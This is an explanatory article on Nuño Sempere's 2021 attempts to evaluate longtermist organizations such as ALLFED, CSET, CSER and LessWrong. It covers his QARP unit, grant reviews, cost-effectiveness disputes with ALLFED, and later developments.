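# Nuño Sempere's 2021 Shallow Evaluations of Longtermist Organizations

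## Sempere's first evaluations, up to June 2021

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) is a post that Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 June 2021. It asks questions about twelve organizations that try to improve the long-term future and gives tentative answers. Sempere wanted to find out whether anyone could evaluate such groups with numbers, as others already did for global health charities. The main result was negative, as he did not arrive at figures that would let a donor rank the twelve. The post was his third evaluation in just over three months, and much of its caution came from mistakes he had made in the first two.

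### Background

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them give to charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. GiveWell's analysts estimate what a charity achieves per dollar, such as how many deaths it prevents by handing out mosquito nets, and convert different kinds of benefit into a common unit so they can rank charities against each other. The estimates require considerable judgement, but they start from things people can count, such as nets delivered and deaths in a controlled trial.

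Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists fund work on pandemics, nuclear war and the risks of advanced AI, and research into which of these problems matter most. This work is hard to evaluate because nobody can run a trial on a catastrophe that happens once or never, and a research paper may matter only if a government or an engineer acts on it decades later. Sempere saw a further difficulty in longtermists' hope of doing more good by working where impact is harder to measure, which he said "plays badly with evaluation efforts". A commenter on *Review of Past Grants*, a later forum post about one longtermist fund, wrote that analysis like GiveWell's "does not exist" for the long-term future, and that donors who want that rigour should stick to global health. The commenter expected such donors to do far less good, probably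 by several orders of magnitude. Longtermists accept the weak evidence because they think the stakes make up for it.

Donors interested in AI safety did have one public guide, the *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which an author writing as Larks published each year from 2016. It was a long review of research in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals. The 2020 edition has sections on 19 research groups, from OpenAI and DeepMind to the volunteer-run AI Safety Camp, which spent $11,162 that year. Six of the twelve organizations that Sempere would evaluate in June 2021 are among them. Larks worked mostly from public information, reading the year's papers and weighing them against each group's budget. He concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure than outreach, and because he thought progress would come through persuading AI researchers.

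Larks also estimated how urgently each group needed money by dividing its reserves by its next annual budget. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley held about $3.9 million and planned to spend $2.2 million, so it had 1.8 years of reserves. He discounted appeals from groups that wanted reserves for much more than 18 months. The review has no scores, but it ends with Larks's own choices, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their minds first. He chose significant donations to CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund, and probably one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers. He would not endorse the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which kept most of its research secret, without tangible evidence of results. An admiring reader, writing in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*,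 thought that drawing conclusions for donors, as Larks did, was much harder than summarizing a year's research.

All this depended on one person with a day job, and QURI hoped for something that could grow. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 as a nonprofit to study forecasting and epistemics (how people form accurate beliefs). By June 2022, according to the forum's entry on the *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, it had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund. Its tools include Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges instead of single numbers. For evaluation, Gooen planned to collect worked examples, let volunteers and inexpensive hires add estimates in something like a prediction market, and later have software estimate the value of many more documents. He wrote that it would be a significant obstacle if careful people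 could not produce the examples even with a lot of work. The institute worked on related projects for about seven years and then stopped new research and software development, as Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*.

### The prize-winning posts (March 2021)

Sempere's first trial was *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021), published on 16 March. The ten posts dated from 2017 and 2018 and covered subjects from a hiring round to companies' promises on animal welfare. Where a post described a project, he usually estimated the project and the write-up separately. Most of the estimates are in a unit he invented for them, the quality-adjusted research paper (QARP). An mQARP is a thousandth of a QARP.

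| Value | Kind of work | Sempere's example |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.1 mQARP | thoughtful comment | a comment on the details of setting up a charity |
| about 1 mQARP | good blog post | a post on influence over short or long timelines |
| about 10 mQARPs | excellent blog post | *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* |
| about 100 mQARPs | fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
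| about 1 QARP | particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10 to 100 QARPs | research agenda | the agenda of the Global Priorities Institute |
| 100 to 1,000 QARPs or more | foundational popular book | *Superintelligence* |
| 1,000 QARPs or more | foundational research | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

Ideally, the steps on the scale would be true ratios, so that one excellent post is worth ten good ones, but Sempere called that part a work in progress. A commenter, jimrandomh, thought the Goodhart paper belonged a level higher because an earlier version had won a $5,000 alignment prize. The commenter also thought the scale overrated agendas and popular books. The scale also doesn't compare causes, so a fairly valuable paper on food security scores the same as a fairly valuable one on AI alignment, even if on reflection one was worth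 twenty of the other.

To avoid counting the same benefit several times, Sempere used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Take a funder (1) and an adviser (2), and let V be the value that any group of them can produce. The adviser's share is

½ × ( [V(2) − V(nobody)] + [V(1 and 2) − V(1)] ).

An adviser without money achieves roughly nothing alone, so the first bracket is about zero. That leaves half the adviser's counterfactual value (the difference the adviser made to the outcome). In practice, Sempere estimated the counterfactual value and divided it by the number of people or groups necessary for the outcome. Who counts as necessary is a judgement call.

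For example, Sempere estimated the value of Larks's 2018 review by how much it improved donors' giving. He put the money it had moved at $100,000 to $1 million, based partly on private information, and split the credit equally among Larks, the donors and the charities. He allowed for a reduction of up to half because some donors would have given to another AI safety group anyway, and for them the review had only improved the choice of group. He estimated how much research the donations funded from the record of Larks's preferred organization, which had produced 12 papers with $3 million. He valued each paper at 50 to 250 mQARPs, and everything else the organization did, such as training researchers and exploring dead ends, at 2 to 20 times as much as the papers.

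With mid-range inputs, $300,000 buys a tenth of that output, or 1.2 papers. At 150 mQARPs each, these are worth 180 mQARPs. If the other work is worth five times as much as the papers, the total is 1,080 mQARPs. Larks's third is 360 mQARPs, or 180 after the largest reduction for donors who merely switched. The published range is 40 to 800 mQARPs. Sempere described this in the text as four excellent forum posts to eight fairly valuable papers, and in his summary table as two posts to six papers.

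That figure seemed inconsistent with Sempere's estimate for a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them gives the whole pot away. Adam Gleave won the 2017 lottery and gave away about $100,000 in grants, which Sempere valued at 500 mQARPs to 4 QARPs. Misha Yagudin, another commenter, found it strange that this was five to ten times the value of a review that had moved at least as much money. Sempere agreed, and pointed to the promise of young organizations, the high cost of AI safety papers and plain error. Some of the gap may also come from his using different methods for the two estimates. For the lottery, he imagined what a new employee of a young charity gets done in a month and settled on 10 to 50 mQARPs. For the AI safety group, he started from published papers, which came to only 2 to 15 mQARPs per person per month.

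All of Sempere's estimates had wide ranges. The widest was for a 2018 conference in Boston, which he credited with moving between $100 and $350,000. He wrote that this is what happens when you "pull too many numbers out of thin air". He still thought the estimates were good enough for choosing between some projects, and the whole exercise had taken only 10 to 30 hours. Sempere had no outcomes from which to learn how far to trust his hunches, as a forecaster would, so he could check his numbers only against other people's intuitions.

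Commenters found mistakes in Sempere's evaluations, and on 24 May he listed three. He had scored one charity's hiring round as a net loss without counting what the charity learned from it, which had helped persuade it to move to London. He had underrated an often-cited critique of the climate charity Cool Earth. He had also probably been too quick to dismiss the possible harm from Gleave's report on the lottery, which was very favourable to one young charity. He called mistakes in three out of ten evaluations "quite brutal", and only a lower bound, since commenters might have missed others. In each case he had overlooked a way the project did good or harm, and a wider range of estimates from the same model would not have fixed that.

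### The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees (June 2021)

For the second trial, at Gooen's suggestion, Sempere evaluated people instead of posts. He examined two rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermist ideas. In late 2018, under new managers, the fund had begun to make more grants, many of them speculative. The second round, reported in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, who by 2021 had had two years to produce something. Gooen had received a grant in that round, and the Long-Term Future Fund (2021) named him as one of three guest managers in May 2021.

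*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) appeared on 16 June. Sempere looked up each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and the related discussion site LessWrong, and followed up on some of them. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something equally valuable if the plan had changed. He wrote that he was aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
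|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Sempere called the outcome "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might be about right for a fund that accepts many failures in return for a few large successes. In his table, however, 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41% of the money. Without the six grants he could find little about, the share is 11 of 17. Those six received more than a third of the funding. Sempere was first inclined to count silence as failure, but when he followed up, he learned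 that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The categories measure success against expectations and ignore its size, so the table would not show whether one grant was worth more than all the others together.

Sempere published two of the individual evaluations. The first covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming a grant of that size every year (the figures he gives come to about 8), and rated the grant more successful than expected. He conceded that he could not measure what matters, which is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. The second evaluation covered a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin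 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Its website was in Russian, so Sempere relied largely on Matyuhin's own account that the money had kept the centre going until 2020 and that it was now running 8 to 12 online events a week. He rated this grant as successful as expected.

The remaining evaluations stayed in a private document, which Sempere showed to some of the fund's managers. In *Measure is unceasing* (2021), a question he posted the same day, he listed five options, from publishing everything to publishing only the totals. He explained that two examples plus the totals had seemed the least risky. He assumed that most grantees had taken risky bets that were worth taking, and that a public verdict of failure could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a wrong one might do disproportionate harm to the person judged. But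 readers learn more from published evaluations and can point out errors in them.

In the June post on organizations, Sempere admitted to two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in his second trial, the fund evaluation, "out of 24 grants" (the table has 23, and he does not explain the difference). That error rate seems much lower than in his March estimates of ten prize-winning posts, at least three of which had significant errors. But anyone on the forum could check the March estimates line by line, while only a handful of people saw most of the judgements on grantees.

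Sempere was also unsure whether evaluators should let their subjects respond before publication. Presenting both perspectives might be more accurate, but collecting them adds a lot of work. Evaluations of public figures and organizations, good or bad, seemed to him generally "fair game". Eight days later, he published his views on twelve organizations.

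## The June 2021 post: its method and its verdicts on six groups not focused on AI

The main text of the June post covers nine organizations, and an appendix covers three more whose evaluations Sempere was less sure about. He left out the groups in Larks's reviews, with six exceptions, to keep the work manageable. He also left out meta-organizations, meaning funders and others that mainly support other people's projects. A note lists 14 groups he could have evaluated and gives a reason for each omission. Six are meta-organizations, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of longtermist work at the time. He was most uncertain about omitting the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting systems. He skipped it for lack of time and because it was too clear how its work would do good, whereas most of the others seemed to him to have "an impenetrable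 fog in their pathway to impact".

### The format

Sempere opens each evaluation with an epistemic status, a line on how sure he is of what follows. For the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), he was fairly sure of his points about the group's model of its own impact but unsure about the quality of its work. For the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he wrote that he was deferring a lot to its self-evaluation.

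For each group, Sempere then wrote a new list of one to a dozen questions that someone would have to answer to quantify the organization's impact. He based his tentative answers on websites, annual reviews and publications, and sometimes on what colleagues had told him. Groups that had published a good annual review were easier to evaluate, but he then started from their own account of their success.

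He also made 27 forecasts, which a script copied from a Google document into Foretold, a forecasting platform. He needed only his own predictions, and on the better-known platform Metaculus he would have had to wait for approval of each question. He hoped that reasoning built on numerical predictions would be more reliable than reasoning alone. People can also check a forecast later. For example, he asked how many full-time equivalents (FTEs, the work of one full-time employee) Rethink Priorities would have producing high-quality longtermist research by 2025. Many of his other questions have no date on which anyone could check the answer, such as whether the Global Priorities Institute was "discovering new and important truths about reality".

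Most of the evaluations end with a short conclusion in words, such as "fairly positive" or "uncertain".

### Why there was no ranking

At first Sempere expected to produce evaluations like GiveWell's, but with many orders of magnitude more uncertainty. He illustrated this in a note with two imaginary organizations. For each unit of money or effort, A produces between 1 and 10⁶ units of good, and B produces between 0.01 and 10³. He would choose A even though the ranges overlap.

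He did not work out how often that choice would be right, but it can be estimated from the example. Suppose each range is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten) and the two are independent. On that scale, A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 / 1.645, or about 1.82. B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5 / 1.645, or about 1.52. The difference between them has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of √(1.82² + 1.52²), or about 2.37, so A beats B about 85% of the time. A donor could act on those odds, so wide ranges alone don't rule out a ranking.

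For real organizations, Sempere would have had to resolve and quantify the uncertainties he had listed for each one, then convert the results to a common unit. He considered several units and adopted none. One was the QARP from his March post, which he thought might be unsatisfactory for comparing different fields. Another was the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist utopia, which according to "oral lore" came from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. A microtopia would measure what longtermists care about, but using it would require estimating how many microtopias a policy report is worth.

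The third possibility was to compare each group with Open Philanthropy's last longtermist dollar, meaning the least valuable thing the funder would still pay for. This is closer to the decision a donor faces, but it still requires estimating the organization's value, as well as the last dollar's.

### Food after a catastrophe

Sempere's evaluation of ALLFED came closest to being fully numerical, because ALLFED was the only one of the twelve organizations for which he examined an explicit cost-effectiveness model. ALLFED studies how to feed people if a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid blocks the sun for years. It looks for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, bacteria that digest natural gas, and protein or other food extracted from leaves. David Denkenberger of ALLFED had built the cost-effectiveness model in Guesstimate, with ranges for its inputs.

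Denkenberger (2018), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, compared spending on these foods with spending on AI safety. For the food side, the model multiplies three quantities:

- the chance of a catastrophe
- the share of humanity's long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy
- the share of that loss that preparation would prevent

It does this once for full-scale nuclear war and once for smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%. Denkenberger got some of the inputs from a survey he sent to 31 researchers who study global catastrophes. Seven replied, including himself. On average, they thought that a nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 17% and that spending $100 million on preparation would prevent 17% of that loss. For the smaller shocks, the average estimates were a 5% loss, with 25% of it preventable by the same spending.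 He deducted a few per cent for moral hazard, since governments might build larger arsenals if they expected people to survive a nuclear winter. For AI safety, he adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project.

The model draws random values from all the ranges many times and counts how often spending on food is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. This was true in about 95% of cases for the next dollar spent on food (Denkenberger gives 90% elsewhere in the same post) and about 60% for the 100 millionth. The share falls because he assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of one more dollar is proportional to one divided by the total spent so far. Comparing averages, he found the next dollar 300 times as cost-effective as AI safety and the 100 millionth three times. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who built a second version of the model, got about 100% of cases for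 the next dollar and 80% for the 100 millionth.

Sempere thought several of the inputs far too optimistic, and replaced them with his own.

| | ALLFED's model | Sempere's version |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on preparation | $30 million to $200 million | $50 million to $50 billion |
| Share of a nuclear war's long-term damage prevented | 3% to 50% | 0% to 5%, later 0% to 15% |
| Chance that the next dollar beats AI risk work | about 95% | about 50% |
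| Chance that $100 million does | about 60% for the last dollar, 80% for the average one | 15% |

He expected large projects to cost more than planned, citing in his notes the Manhattan Project, which began modestly and cost nearly $2 billion, and the overruns on the F-35 fighter. He endorsed the 50% but not the 15%, which he said should probably be higher. He did not say which inputs he would change to raise it.

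Sempere thought the fall from 95% to 50% made ALLFED's figure look untrustworthy. But he called an even chance of beating AI risk work "still pretty good", and took it to show that the case for the food work held up under much more pessimistic assumptions. Logarithmic returns help explain why. A critic who thinks the food work is a hundred times less valuable than Denkenberger does can still value the next dollar about as highly as Denkenberger values the 100 millionth. The case is less robust if the first few million dollars are less productive than a logarithmic curve implies.

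Sempere also found that his estimates of the risk differed depending on whether he thought about one year or the next hundred, perhaps because he was reluctant to go below 1% even for a single year. The difference can be large, since a 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century. He mostly derived his yearly figures from his estimates for the century.

Denkenberger replied in the comments two days later that the cost of preparation does not include scaling up production. He said governments would convert paper factories to make food after the catastrophe rather than spend billions beforehand. He cited a paper in which he and his co-authors estimated that without such foods, people would spend about $90 trillion on stored food and about 10% of the population would survive. With such foods at $2.50 per dry kilogram, they estimated that 97% would survive and spending would be about $20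 trillion.

Denkenberger also explained that the 3% to 50% was the share of the loss that preparation would prevent. Sempere had read it as a share of humanity's whole future and had objected that nobody could affect so much of it. In Denkenberger's example, nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening over 30 years and would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 10%, and preparation would prevent half of that loss. The expected gain is 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5 percentage points. If the war happens, preparation saves 5% of humanity's potential, rather than the 50% implied by Sempere's reading. With the survey's averages of 17% for the loss and 17% for the share prevented, the same chance of war gives a gain of about 0.3 points.

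Sempere accepted the correction. He raised his range for the damage prevented to 0% to 15% in his copy of the model but did not change the post. ALLFED's numbers now seemed "less high (but still very high)" to him. He conceded less on the cost of preparation. His range had assumed some factories already running and supply chains in place, and he thought the benefit of the cheaper plan might be 2 to 10 times lower. He expected any preparation to fail at least partly, because officials would ignore or forget it. He doubted that someone with $100 million in 1980 could have made the COVID-19 pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis more than 10% better. Denkenberger answered that governments had already put billions into preparing for pandemics, while ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding populations through a catastrophe lasting several years. He also wanted to spend part of the money on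 keeping institutions up to date as their staff changed. The exchange ended there, and neither man had data on how well such plans survive.

Some of Sempere's colleagues thought ALLFED was not particularly competent, and he asked for independent experts to assess it. He also complained that ALLFED had not answered his inquiries about its budget and staff. Denkenberger found no record of the inquiries, and Sempere concluded that he had probably confused allfed.org with the group's real domain, allfed.info. Michael Aird, who worked at two of the twelve organizations, added that much of ALLFED's value might lie in training its many volunteers, and that poor training could do harm. Sempere had listed the effect on the team among his questions but had not answered it.

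Denkenberger and his co-authors did not move towards Sempere's estimates. In 2022 Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues published a journal version of the analysis, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. One version of its model gives about 98% confidence for the next dollar and 84% for the 100 millionth. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, then had experts evaluate the paper. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*. Sempere had wanted this kind of outside review, though it covered one paper and not the organization's competence. ALLFED continued to cite his evaluation. JuanGarcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, quoted both his strong disagreement with the group's estimates and his view that the case for its work was "relatively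 solid". By then ALLFED had halved its programmes and its team because funders had moved most of their money to AI and AI-linked biological risks.

### Five shorter verdicts

Of these groups, Sempere judged the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations most favourably. It tries to make British politicians take account of people not yet born. It had 75 parliamentarians and had spent about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020. It had campaigned for a commissioner for future generations and persuaded the House of Lords to set up a one-year inquiry into how Britain prepares for major risks. The group said it had not yet changed government policy. Sempere did not hold this against it, because longtermists had no ambitious policy programme for it to promote. If they wrote one later, the group would have a head start of more than two years in Parliament.

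He considered three ways in which the group might do harm. A clumsy introduction to longtermism could put politicians off the idea, its leaders might be ill-suited to running a much larger organization, and its existence might discourage someone better from starting one. The last worried him most, but he thought effective altruism had too few people with policy expertise for this to be the main problem. If the group wanted to hire someone, funding it would be at the top of his list. He was very sure only that the group cost little. His case for its value rested on a plausible theory of impact (an account of how, step by step, the work is supposed to do good) and on contacts that the group had not yet used to change a policy.

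Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had done well-regarded work on invertebrate welfare and was expanding into longtermism. Sempere declined to judge the new team because it was so small that he would have been "evaluating individuals". He expected good research given the group's record, but thought the invertebrate work would be hard to match. Linch Zhang, one of the two researchers he named, supplied staffing figures in the comments. The team then had 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff. Over 2021, it would have about 1.9 years of full-time work from employees, 2.65 counting paid interns, and 3 counting a volunteer as well. Zhang added that the internships were mainly meant to let interns test their fit for research and give their managers experience. A donor who divided the team's output by all three years of work would therefore underrate its researchers.

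The Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance was new, and Sempere's advice would apply to almost any new longtermist group. He supposed that a few new organizations achieve a great deal and most achieve little. On that assumption, a funder should back many of them and drop most after about two years, when their promise has become clearer. He thought the Simon Institute was worth funding on those terms, though he was not very certain. He acknowledged that the policy would be hard on the people involved. He also noted that longtermists have only uncertain proxies for success, without the revenue and user growth that Silicon Valley investors can track. His review of Long-Term Future Fund grantees suggests that two years may be too short, since he could still find very little about some of them.

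80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had a budget of about $3 million and around 19 full-time-equivalent staff in 2020, so it cost roughly four times as much per employee as the parliamentary group. Its staff measured its impact mainly by counting the people who changed their career plans and weighting each change by how much good it was likely to do. But in its own review, 80,000 Hours conceded that plan changes probably captured only a minority of the value, and that most of its past impact might have come from turning effective altruists towards longtermism. Sempere found this plausible and thought that, if so, the focus on careers was misguided. He compared it to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

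An evaluator could try to correct for this by measuring career plan changes and scaling up, but Sempere had found that this leads to large errors. An evaluator who guesses that plan changes make up a fifth of the total multiplies by five, while one who guesses a tenth multiplies by ten and gets an answer twice as large. The chief executive wanted to add 4.5 full-time-equivalent staff in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022. Sempere, who relied mostly on the organization's own review, remained uncertain whether the expansion was worth it.

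The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, one of the three groups in the appendix, promotes academic research in philosophy and economics on how to do the most good with limited resources. Sempere listed several ways such work could matter. Large funders might move money after a small change in their philosophical views, an academic consensus might support longtermist policies, and Parliament might listen to an Oxford professor because of the title, whatever the professor's subject. He thought the institute was mainly aiming for academic consensus and hiring economists to gain the prestige that brings influence. He was confused about the value of its papers, although people he respected had told him some were great. He ended up "fairly uncertain" and preferred the economics.

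### The general observations

Sempere wrote that he had no overarching conclusions and offered separate observations instead. He found the field messy and very far from allowing GiveWell-style comparisons. He still thought it plausible that some organizations were much more valuable than others for the same resources, so a ranking would be useful if someone could produce one.

One mundane obstacle to evaluating the organizations was that many list affiliates who work part-time, study for a doctorate elsewhere or belong to several groups at once, so an outsider can't easily tell how many people produced the work or what it cost. Another was that so many had recruited famous advisers that Sempere learned less than he might have from seeing someone like Elon Musk or the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a board. He asked readers whether he should have judged every group by the same criteria, and how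 a donor should divide money among groups in different fields even if every question were answered.

The deeper obstacle is that longtermists look for impact that is hard to measure. Sempere connected this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming for it. An organization that aims for measurable results will drift away from doing as much good as it can, so a longtermist has reason to look beyond the groups with the best numbers. He added that this might also make it harder to set priorities among longtermist projects.

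## The June 2021 post: its verdicts on six groups working on AI risk

Sempere had no cost-effectiveness model like ALLFED's to examine for the six groups working on AI risk, so he used what other evidence he could find, including testimony to Congress and counts of readers' votes. Several of his verdicts depend more on his own impressions or on other people's opinions.

### CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, in Washington, studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. It publishes research, translates Chinese policy documents and ran a forecasting platform. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET's founding in 2019, it expressed a worry that CSET might lead governments to regulate AI too early by drawing attention to it as a security matter. Sempere paid particular attention to CSET's testimony for this reason.

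Sempere summarized seven testimonies, five to congressional committees and two to a commission that advises Congress on China. Two witnesses gave affiliations other than CSET, one with OpenAI and the other with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wasn't sure how much the OpenAI testimony should count towards CSET's impact. The subjects ranged from AI's effect on cyberattacks to whether China was about to overtake the United States. One witness urged senators to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, and warned that using AI in critical systems without checking its reliability would be dangerous.

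Sempere found the testimonies thoughtful and mostly careful. He thought they were unlikely to have done harm, but he could not tell whether any had changed a policy. Some of the research bothered him because it accepted the idea of an AI race with China. He also noted that the two American parties disagreed about openness and recruiting foreign talent, both of which CSET supported, and asked whether people might come to see CSET as partisan. He counted it in CSET's favour that it could grow quickly because it did not look specifically for effective altruists when hiring, but added that the people it hired might not share longtermist aims.

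CSET had no annual review for Sempere to start from, and he relied on the judgment of Open Philanthropy, which had given it $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021. Without the second grant, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable, but been fairly unsure whether it was a good bet compared with the alternatives. He had a reason to defer, since Open Philanthropy probably had private information about how CSET influenced policy. But because his verdict relies on the grants, it tells little to a donor who already knew about them.

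Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, which CSET said brought the total for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The think tank then had more than 50 full-time staff, and some of its former staff worked at the White House. Sempere had asked whether CSET's researchers were well placed to join an administration and whether its influence would turn into policy, and both questions can be answered from their careers. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and Buchanan helped restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China. It is unclear how much of this to credit to CSET, since both men might have reached the same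 posts with the same views from somewhere else.

CSET's funding also drew political criticism. In 2024, Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows on loan to the government might be serving their organizations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife provides most of Open Philanthropy's money and who invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Sempere had found CSET's funding reassuring and had expected any partisan trouble to come from its policy positions.

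CSET has kept its access to Republican politicians despite the criticism. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists testimony to committees in both houses of a Republican-controlled Congress and a conference on China's use of AI where John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech. CSET also reported that Helen Toner, its interim executive director, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. The largest donors on CSET's 2025 gift list are Craig Falls and Google.org. Open Philanthropy is not on the list under its old or new name, but its earlier grants ran until 2025, so its absence does not show that it has stopped funding CSET.

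### CSER

Sempere judged Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, most harshly. A colleague had told him that something "weird" was going on there, and he was surprised to agree. He skimmed the past work of the researchers listed on CSER's website and sorted them by whether he thought their work was valuable from a longtermist view. He counted about 5 as aligned in this sense and about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", and was uncertain about 4. CSER also had 6 support staff. He concluded that CSER had a small group of strong researchers but too many others working on things he did not expect to matter.

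By this count, 22% of the 23 researchers were aligned, or 39% if all the uncertain ones were too. The label for the largest group does not distinguish productive scholars with other priorities from people who hardly published. Sempere did not say who was in which group, so readers could make their own count from the staff page but could not check his. He had also heard his colleague's opinion before he started counting.

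Even an accurate count would be little help in deciding whether to give CSER money. If a few researchers produce most of the value, as Sempere supposed a few new organizations do, the five could produce more than everyone else combined. And if universities or other funders pay for the rest, a longtermist donor might be able to support the five alone. The low proportion matters more for an unrestricted gift, which CSER could spend on any of its researchers. Sempere reported in the post that commenters on a draft had called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective". He otherwise liked the parliamentary group for future generations, but its closeness to CSER made him hesitant, and he would have been happier if most of its outside advisers had come from Oxford.

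Sempere had labelled the evaluation "unmitigated inside view". In forecasting, an inside view usually means reasoning from the details of a case, and an outside view means reasoning from similar cases, but people use both terms loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just written a post about this loose usage, asked what Sempere had meant. Kokotajlo guessed it meant "This is just how things seem to me", with no attempt to defer to others or correct for bias. Misha Yagudin gave a 75% chance that Sempere would accept a similar reading, in which he was presenting his impressions of which research directions were valuable and others might reasonably disagree. Yagudin also gave a 33% chance that Sempere had just used the term carelessly.

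Sempere replied that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work was valuable and probably knew more about it than he did. He said he should perhaps have averaged his opinion with theirs, and that he had used the label to warn readers that he had not. Kokotajlo objected that the same was true of nearly every organization in the post. Sempere agreed, but said it had stood out to him with CSER because the evaluation was so negative. In August he confirmed that Yagudin's reading was also right.

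Kokotajlo's objection matters when comparing the verdicts. Sempere had deferred heavily to 80,000 Hours' account of itself and to Open Philanthropy's opinion of CSET, but he judged CSER on his own impression alone. This difference may explain some of the gap between his verdict on CSER and his verdicts on the others.

### LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, and much of the writing there is about AI alignment. Sempere thought the site did good by prompting research and by building a community able to work on important problems. He tried to quantify the research by counting votes.

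Readers cast about 40,000 votes on LessWrong posts in 2020. Sempere assumed, as a rough approximation, that 100 votes corresponded to two weeks of a researcher's work.

40,000 / 100 × 2 = 800 researcher-weeks

Sempere converted 800 weeks into 200 months, counting four weeks to a month, and then into 17 years. At 52 weeks to a year, the total is 15.4 years. LessWrong had about 6 full-time-equivalent staff, so either figure supports his conclusion that it produced substantially more than one year of research for each year of staff time.

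However, he gave no argument for the exchange rate, and he said a key question was whether many of the posts would have appeared elsewhere anyway. The table shows how the result changes with both assumptions.

| Work represented by 100 votes | If no post would have appeared elsewhere | If half would have | If three quarters would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 30.8 years | 15.4 years | 7.7 years |
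| 2 weeks (Sempere's rate) | 15.4 years | 7.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 week | 7.7 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| half a week | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

At Sempere's rate, about 39% of the research has to depend on the site to match the staff's six years of work. If 100 votes represent less than about four working days, LessWrong falls short even if it gets credit for all the research. Votes are also a poor measure of work. A popular post may take an afternoon to write, and the same posts would probably collect more votes if the readership doubled. The calculation also leaves out the time of the writers, who did the research, often on another employer's salary. Sempere noted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about a quarter of the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's review of 2018.

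He warned that he was using the figures to check his intuitions and that they were not the main reason for his view. His second measure was the number of new users who had earned a lot of karma, the site's points for well-received writing. He put this at around ten a year and thought that ten such people might produce as much as a small or medium-sized research institute. But he counted only 14 users who had joined since the start of 2019 and passed 500 karma, which is fewer than six a year, partly because recent members had had less time to earn points. Only about 3 of the 14 belonged to organizations aligned with effective altruism, so he thought most of the growth came from outside them.

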